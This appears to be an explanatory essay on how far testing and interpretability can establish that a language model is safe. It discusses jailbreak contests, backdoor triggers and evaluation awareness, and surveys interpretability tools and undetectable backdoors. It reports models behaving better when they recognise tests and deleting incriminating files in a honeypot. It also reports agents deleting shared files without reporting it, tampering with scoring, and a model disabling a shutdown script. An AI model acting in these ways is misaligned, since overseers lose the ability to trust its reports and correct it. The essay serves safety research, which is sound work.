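Passing tests is even weaker evidence of security when attackers can choose their inputs. The security company Gray Swan pays people to attack AI models in public contests. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Across all models, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.3% for the most resistant model. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them against that model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so the average probably understates what the best attackers can do.

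A backdoor is the extreme case. If the trigger is one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹² possible sequences, and a tester who tries 10,000 of them at random has one chance in 100 million of finding it. Ordinary users won't type it either, so the agent could pass its tests and work normally until the attacker sends the trigger.

### Forecasting from near misses

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request a hundred times may still comply on a later try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, which gives a developer more information than a pass or a fail. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones found rise in a regular pattern as more queries are tested.

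The pattern is easiest to see in powers of ten. Suppose the worst query in a typical batch of 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in a batch of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who has not seen a single failure in 1,000 queries can then predict that a larger deployment will probably produce some. (These numbers are invented. The actual method fits the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.)

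Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They also forecast, with fairly small errors, how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

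This addresses the problem of scale well, and an estimate within a factor of ten is accurate enough for many decisions. It replaces most of the three billion tests with an assumption that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues checked that assumption over at most three orders of magnitude. Their test queries and deployment queries also came from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

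The method also needs near misses, and a model with a backdoor may not produce any.

### A model that recognises the test

The arithmetic so far depends on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Evaluation gaming, in which a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, breaks that assumption. Running more tests of the same kind does not help, since the model can recognise those too.

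The best-documented case is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the report published with the model. One set of tests used 100 honeypots, invented situations where the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. In one of them, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but the model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

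Anthropic's researchers tested whether the good behaviour depended on the suspicion. They gave the model two short prompts, one saying the assistant was being tested and the other saying it was talking with a user. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gave a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". They then pushed the model's activations the opposite way while it worked through the honeypots. They tried 14 directions in all, found by this and other methods.

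Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9% of the honeypots, although for most directions the rate was between 0 and 5%. The model never misbehaved when the researchers pushed it just as hard along ten randomly chosen directions, so disturbing the model is not enough to explain the misbehaviour.

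In the scenario with the files, the model normally refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the signal, it deleted them. So a tester cannot rule out evaluation gaming by setting aside the transcripts in which the model mentions that it may be in a test.

The effect varied a good deal between sets of tests:

| Test set | Share of runs where the model voiced suspicion | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions after suppression |
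|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but it listed reasons for caution. Suppressing the signals of test recognition may have damaged the model's reasoning, or the suppressed directions may have carried some ethical content as well as the idea of a test. The result could also occur without scheming, since noticing a test might remind the model of its principles. Even with the signals suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage tests.

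Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same experiment. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025), they write that Sonnet 4.5 was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, and conclude that "The tests weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness." The team's leader, Nanda, gives much the same account in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) and stresses how crude the successful method was. The team concedes that such tests are highly contrived. It also accepts that a direction could contain something that induces misbehaviour by itself, but doubts that this happened here.

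Anthropic's interpretation fits the data better. If the tests had measured only awareness, suppressing it should have returned misbehaviour to near its old level. In the sabotage tests, misbehaviour rose to only a few per cent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. In the financial-crimes tests, the model rarely voiced suspicion and behaved well anyway. The word "deliberately" also goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment shows that the signals affect behaviour but not why they do.

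DeepMind's researchers are right that nobody could take the 0% at face value, which is the point that matters most for testing. The 8 or 9% comes from a model whose activations the researchers had altered. No customer uses that model, so this isn't the rate in real use either.

A participant in the online discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* argues that Sonnet 4.5 also did well on tests it could not tell apart from real work, so awareness of being tested cannot be the main explanation for its good results. Another replies that a model with a hidden plan would misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident. If so, these tests would miss it too, and the rule of three shows how many would be needed to catch something so rare.

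Anthropic decided not to publish full results for one set of tests on its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was being tested, and that all the tests were variants of three scenarios. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

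### Test awareness in 2026

Newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion that it is being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal signals largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour by then. Evaluators outside the companies have begun to study the problem too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and examined whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real deployment.

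Anthropic had an AI judge look for test awareness in signals from inside Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, the judge linked that awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because readers of the system card learn that awareness often matters but cannot correct the other results for it.

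An easy way to start measuring the effect is to tell the model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of a honeypot task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

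The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well rather than as information about the test. Still, the experiment doesn't alter the model's internals, so it avoids the main doubt about the Sonnet 4.5 results. It also suggests that a low cheating rate on an obvious test can mislead. Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 across peralice's wider set of honeypots, but it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. peralice had the impression that the two models exploit weak graders about equally.

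### What a measured rate tells a buyer

Behavioural measurements are still useful. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a good one, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Tampering with the scoring also counts as cheating. Each model attempts every version of a scenario five times.

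Models differ widely in how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These rates are very useful to a buyer, because a company that gives an agent 1,000 similar tasks a day should expect about eight cheats from Astra and more than 600 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The maker's name is a poor guide, since another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

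Small gaps between scores mean much less than large ones. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1% and Astra 0.8%, and with only 25 scenarios, that difference could easily be due to chance or a quirk of one scenario. Astra's score also doesn't show that it would keep the personnel record confidential, because the test measures cheating in general rather than that particular failure.

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents cheating on small tasks as a warning about settings where more is at stake. Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, offers some support, since models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A high rate of cheating is a good reason to reject a model for sensitive work, but a low rate on small tasks is only weak evidence of how the model will behave when a great deal is at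 stake.

Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% is the hardest of these to interpret. Keeping the scenarios private stops a model from learning the answers in advance, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Gray Swan could check for this by running the same scenarios with and without peralice's extra line. If the cheating rate drops with the line included, the model behaves differently when a scenario appears to be a test, and a buyer should expect more cheating in real use than the published score indicates.

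## How much of a model's inside can researchers read today?

Researchers can read parts of what a large model computes, and in 2026 they learned to read more. But nobody has a complete account of any large model, and researchers usually can't check directly whether they have read a part correctly. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both turned away from trying to explain whole models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, Cammarata suggests that they may have given up too early.

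Researchers want to find out how a model reaches its answers. Suppose someone asks a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has, and it answers "8". It may have worked out that the animal is a spider and recalled that spiders have eight legs, or it may have learned that the answer to questions about webs and legs is usually 8.

### Neurons and superposition

The smallest unit that researchers try to read is a neuron, which combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Each layer of a language model has one or more blocks of neurons, called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). In many current models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these the neuron's two poles, and they can mean different things.

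To work out what a neuron represents, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model, collects the passages that produce the neuron's most extreme outputs, and looks for what they have in common. If they are all about spiders, the neuron may represent spiders. The researcher can then test that label by checking whether it predicts which new passages will activate the neuron, or by switching the neuron off and seeing which answers get worse.

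For years, attempts to interpret individual neurons mostly failed. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

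The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Someone who studies neuron 1 alone finds that it responds to both cats and chairs, with no apparent connection between them. Pairing lets a network represent many more concepts than it has neurons, because 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

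Using pairs of neurons to represent concepts creates ambiguity. Four neurons form six pairs, so they could represent six concepts. But if all four fire at once, the active pairs could be 1-2 and 3-4, 1-3 and 2-4, or 1-4 and 2-3. The scheme works only if few concepts are present at the same time. If networks do this, the choice of which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary, and researchers will learn little by reading neurons one at a time.

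### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the packing. It converts a list of activations, **a**, into a much longer list of "features", **f**, and then rebuilds the activations from the features. If **â** is the rebuilt version, training typically minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where no feature can be negative. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. In the four-neuron example, an autoencoder could learn six features, one for each pair. Given activations of 1, 1, 0, 0, it would switch on just the feature for neurons 1 and 2. Given 1, 1, 1, 1, it would have three equally accurate and equally cheap ways to explain them, and nothing in the formula favours the one the network uses.

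Researchers label features the way they label neurons, by looking at the passages that activate them most. To check the autoencoder as a whole, they put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. A perfect score seems highly unrealistic, according to *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, and nobody knows how much error is acceptable. Larger autoencoders also find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, so a list of features may never be complete.

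### Circuit tracing

A label describes what a feature or neuron represents, but not what the model does with it. Researchers study that with circuit tracing, which works backwards from an output, such as the "8" in the spider question. They estimate how much each active feature contributed to the output, usually by multiplying the feature's strength by the output's sensitivity to that feature. They then repeat the process for each large contributor and drop the small ones. The result is a graph, which here might run from "webs" to "spider" to "8". To test the graph, they suppress or replace the "spider" feature and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

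Such a graph covers one prompt and may not carry over to similar ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that models sometimes follow different, seemingly arbitrary procedures for variations of the same task. Even when researchers have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one part, they can sometimes alter its knowledge of that concept by changing another part. A successful intervention on one part therefore shows that the part matters for that prompt, but other parts may be able to perform the same function.

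### Probes

A probe tests for one concept that the researcher chose in advance. To build one for spiders, a researcher could collect 1,000 passages about spiders and 1,000 about other things, and record the model's activations **a** on each. A simple program then finds weights **w** and a constant *b* for which **w**·**a** + *b* is positive for the spider passages and negative for the rest. The researcher then measures how well the probe classifies passages that were held back.

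But these labels describe the passages, not what the model computed, so a probe can learn anything that tends to accompany the label. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks, and probes that detect it with little enough compute to run in real time. The result is useful, but the evidence doesn't establish the title's claim. The signal might come from the kind of task that invites cheating, and even a signal specific to cheating would not show that the model "knows" anything. Probes also don't help detect an aim that nobody thought to collect examples of.

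### Turning activations into words

Some newer tools produce words directly. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines one family of these tools, lenses, as anything that turns activations into "somewhat human-interpretable, maybe causally relevant output".

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, measures how sensitive a model's output is to its activations. If raising one activation by 0.1 raises the model's score for the word "spider" by 0.3, the slope is 3. A Jacobian is a table of such slopes. The slopes vary between texts, so the researchers average the tables over many positions in many texts. They use the averaged table to convert a new set of activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and read the highest-scoring words.

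Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens reads to the thoughts people can describe, as opposed to the unconscious processing that adjusts their posture. 量子位's Chinese news report *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意識」* recounts the experiments. When Claude answered the question about the web-spinning animal, "spider" appeared in the lens partway through, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction in the activations with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

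These swaps are good evidence that the model uses what the lens finds, but the lens leaves a lot out. When the researchers deleted everything the lens could read, which was never more than a tenth of the activations, Claude's multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but it still wrote grammatically, classified sentiment and picked facts out of a passage. A backdoor that works without multi-step reasoning might therefore run entirely in the part the lens can't read.

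The lens can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in a text give slopes erratic enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and combines the tables using learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The improved version more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

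Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole passages instead of single words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study, one to turn an activation into a written explanation and the other to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. The pair scores better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, for example, the explanation showed that the model had planned to end on "rabbit" before reaching the last word.

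The same tool suggested that Claude often recognises tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the tool's explanations showed signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The low figure for real conversations means that the tool does not produce false signs of test awareness everywhere, but it could still produce them on inputs that look like tests.

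Explanations can be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. The training rewards an explanation if the other copy can rebuild the activation from it, whether or not the explanation is true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them with other methods before fully trusting them. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation it reads, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much computation.

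### No answer key

If an explanation of a model's activations mentions a jacket that isn't in the text, the error is easy to catch by reading the text. An invented thought is much harder to catch because, as Anthropic points out, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can compare the explanation with the truth. Training adjusts the weights without recording what any of them are for, and asking the model doesn't settle the matter because its reply is just more output. Researchers therefore have to use indirect checks.

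| Tool | What it produces | Usual check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading single neurons | A label for each neuron or pole | Whether the label predicts when the neuron fires | Rare inputs outside the sample |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | How well the features rebuild the activations | Whether the model uses those features |
| Circuit tracing | A graph of steps for one prompt | Whether changing a step changes the answer | Small contributions and other prompts |
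| Probe | A score for one concept | Accuracy on labelled examples | Whether it tracks the concept or something that accompanies it |
| Jacobian lens | A list of words | Whether swapping a word's direction changes the answer | Anything that does not correspond to a word |
| Natural language autoencoder | A passage of text | Whether a second model can rebuild the activation | Whether each statement in the passage is true |

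An explanation that passes several of these checks deserves more trust than one that passes only one. But if the model uses a concept that people have no word for, tools that express everything in human concepts could all miss it. Researchers can also test a tool by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether the tool finds it, though a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

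### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping that they would make any activation readable. The team made progress on standard measures, such as the error in the rebuilt activations, but this taught it little about whether the method worked. It learned more by trying to use the features the autoencoders found. It had predicted that a classifier built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results were similarly poor when researchers used the features to make models unlearn things. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than simple steering at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

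Sparse autoencoders did turn up things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. The team concluded that they are good for exploring, but that researchers who already know what to look for do better by building a dataset for it. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

In December 2025, the team announced that it had also given up its larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes progress by the team and others as disappointing. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, that of large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length. More capable models had also allowed researchers to study new safety questions directly. The team now picks a concrete task relevant to safety and starts with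 the simplest method that might work.

Researchers sometimes investigate a model's behaviour without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, researchers read its chain of thought and found that conflicting instructions had confused the model. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, the model always complied.

The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already become pessimistic. In the introduction to a 2025 interview, Robert Wiblin writes that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues more generally that a model whose weights fill a terabyte may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

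A commenter on DeepMind's post objects that nobody can foresee how a great discovery will be useful, and that Newton could not have justified his work by predicting its uses. The team accepts that basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that more ambitious work might succeed with time, but it wants more researchers to work on practical problems.

Anthropic kept the goal of fully explaining how models work for longer. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved away from that goal, towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

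Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so their outputs may reveal less, and tools that read activations matter more. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. But Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is going well. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

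The decisions of these two well-equipped teams are good evidence of what they expect to be useful soon. They are weaker evidence of what anyone could achieve in ten years, and neither team showed that full understanding is impossible.

### The case for readable neurons

Cammarata thinks the field lost confidence for a bad reason. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. A car detector in the image model InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the two researchers thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

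InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed almost unreadable. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training data, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were readable too. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron.

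For language models, the main evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Results were similar for models with trillions of weights.

Many of the odd mixtures seem to come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect more related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might call it a random mixture.

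The explanation is plausible, but a person with enough imagination can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so the best evidence is a neuron's history during training. As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as "one thing", so it is better read as a rough guide than as a measurement.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and built a method that traces circuits using neurons directly. If the result holds up, researchers can trace circuits without a sparse autoencoder, a second network that introduces its own errors.

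*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, tests the labels more rigorously on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

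The researchers then switched neurons off and replaced their outputs with ones simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. This is a much better test than asking whether a description sounds right, because a vague one would fail. The 95% result is less impressive because random text is an easy contrast. A description that distinguishes passages about Colorado from random text might not distinguish them from passages about Utah.

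Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter at any one step. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models to see whether the result depends on size. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons it needed for each token. In all four families of ordinary models, where every token passes through every neuron, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. But they needed more neurons in total:

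| Family | Sizes, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The study also found that the Goodfire paper's figure of 7.8% depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which handles every token, untouched. Counting that expert too, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

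The study's title overstates its results. The study measured how many neurons a model needs, not whether people can understand them, so it does not contradict Cammarata's 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to test next. It does show that a large model would not be easy to follow even if its neurons were readable, because explaining a single token may involve hundreds of thousands of them.

More money may soon depend on how much of a model's inside researchers can read. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire would benefit from evidence that neurons are readable, which is another reason for outside groups to repeat the labelling experiments.

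### What 2 to 4% leaves unexplained

Qwen3-32B's published configuration lists 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, which makes

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons,

or 3,276,800 poles. If 2 to 4% of them are not understood, that leaves between about 66,000 and 131,000 poles. Another 229,000 or so have two related jobs.

This is a remarkable scientific improvement on 2023, when almost every neuron looked meaningless, but the number of unexplained poles is still large for security purposes. An attacker's backdoor would probably need far fewer than 66,000 poles, and the unexplained ones would be a good place to hide it, if it could be hidden at all.

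The unexplained remainder would also be active constantly. The study of 23 models found that Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative, needs about 187,000 neurons for each token. If 2 to 4% of those were unexplained, every token would depend on roughly 3,700 to 7,500 unexplained neurons. This estimate is rough because it applies one model's percentage to another and assumes that the unexplained poles are as active as the rest. Cammarata's closer look at strong activations, in small samples, suggests that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

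### From parts to the whole

Even if researchers explained every remaining pole, the resulting dictionary of 3.3 million entries would not establish a limit on what the model might do.

The toy network with two ReLU units has the same problem. Complete descriptions of the two units prove only that the output is at most 2. Proving the true limit of 1 also requires knowing that the units never fire together. Qwen3-32B's neurons form about 1.3 trillion pairs, and some of the relationships that matter will involve many neurons at once. They will also involve the model's attention mechanism, which a dictionary of neurons does not cover.

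An unwanted action also does not need a separate part of the model. To leak the personnel record, the office agent has to find a file, summarise it and address an email, all of which it does every day. The labels on the relevant neurons could all describe harmless functions. The leak results from how those parts combine on a particular message, and a circuit trace shows that combination only for messages somebody has already tried.

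The descriptions are based on samples of text. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mostly deals with Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes. A researcher with a smaller sample could have missed the second role and written a description that was right nearly all the time, which is not enough against an attacker.

DeepMind's team suspects that networks combine some readable structure, which drives most of what they do, with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made good progress on the structure but little on the tail. They could give a security guarantee without explaining the tail if they could prove a limit on how much it can change the model's output. But such limits were sometimes too loose to be useful even for the very small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied. The 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues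 measured is an average over ordinary text, so it shows how little the weak activations usually matter, but not how much they could matter on an input designed to exploit them.

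## Can someone who has the weights find a planted flaw?

Someone who has a model's weights can often find a planted flaw if they have a clean earlier version to compare it with and the attacker did not prepare for their detection method. Without those advantages, auditors have missed many planted flaws, and in some experiments all of them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that an attacker can hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of model so well that nobody could find it in practice, even by studying every weight.

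Researchers who plant a flaw themselves know what an auditor ought to find, so they can count how often auditors find it.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an early version of the problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password that opened any account whenever it translated Unix's login program. The login program's source code would be unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source code could still see the alteration.

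But a compiler is itself a program that another compiler has to translate. Thompson's second trick was to make the altered compiler recognise when it was translating a compiler and add both tricks to the result. He could then delete the tricks from the source code, and every new compiler built with the altered one would still add the password, even though the source looked clean. Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot show that a program is trustworthy if somebody else supplied the tools that processed it.

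David A. Wheeler's later method partly solves this problem. It translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to translate the same source code again, and compares the final product with the suspect bit by bit. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that its source code doesn't explain, unless the unrelated compiler has the same trick in it.

For a language model, the training data and training program correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the machine code. Wheeler's comparison is much harder here because repeating the training of a large model is very expensive, and tiny differences in how computers round numbers usually lead to different weights even when nobody has tampered with the training.

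### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this kind of worry can be justified. Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The contractor keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few details of an application.

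Let *M*₀ be an honestly trained model and *M*₁ a backdoored one. A detector is any program that examines a model for a feasible amount of time and then either flags it or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector, the difference

|P(the detector flags *M*₁) − P(the detector flags *M*₀)|

is too small to be of any use. A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models would then also flag about 90% of clean ones. What "undetectable" means in practice depends on what the detector may examine. In the black-box version it can only run the model on inputs of its choice. In the white-box version it also gets the weights, the design of the network and the training data.

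The black-box result covers every kind of model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it works normally. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input where the backdoored model and the original differ. An auditor who can look inside the model has an easier job, because the part that checks signatures is visible.

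The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a hidden layer of random numbers, where training adjusts only the last layer. One type uses random waves, called random Fourier features, and another uses random ReLU units. The attacker draws numbers that look random but have a pattern along one secret direction, and nudging an input in that direction changes the network's answer. Detecting the pattern in the waves means solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Detecting it in the ReLU units means solving a version of sparse principal component analysis. Most cryptographers and computer scientists believe that solving either problem takes an infeasible amount of time.

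In the white-box case, the attacker can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Like a reader of Thompson's source code, a bank that checked the program and every line of the data would find nothing wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a detector that works on every model, but a detector could still catch most backdoors people actually plant. The white-box proof also doesn't carry over to large language models, because it requires a hidden layer that stays random, and training a language model changes all of its layers.

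The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training run. An attacker who can only add documents to the training data does not choose the random numbers and must accept the weights that training produces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. The theorem does not apply to accidental flaws either, which may be hard to find, but not because somebody used a secret key to hide them.

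### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a user can sometimes get correct answers from a backdoored model without learning whether it has a backdoor.

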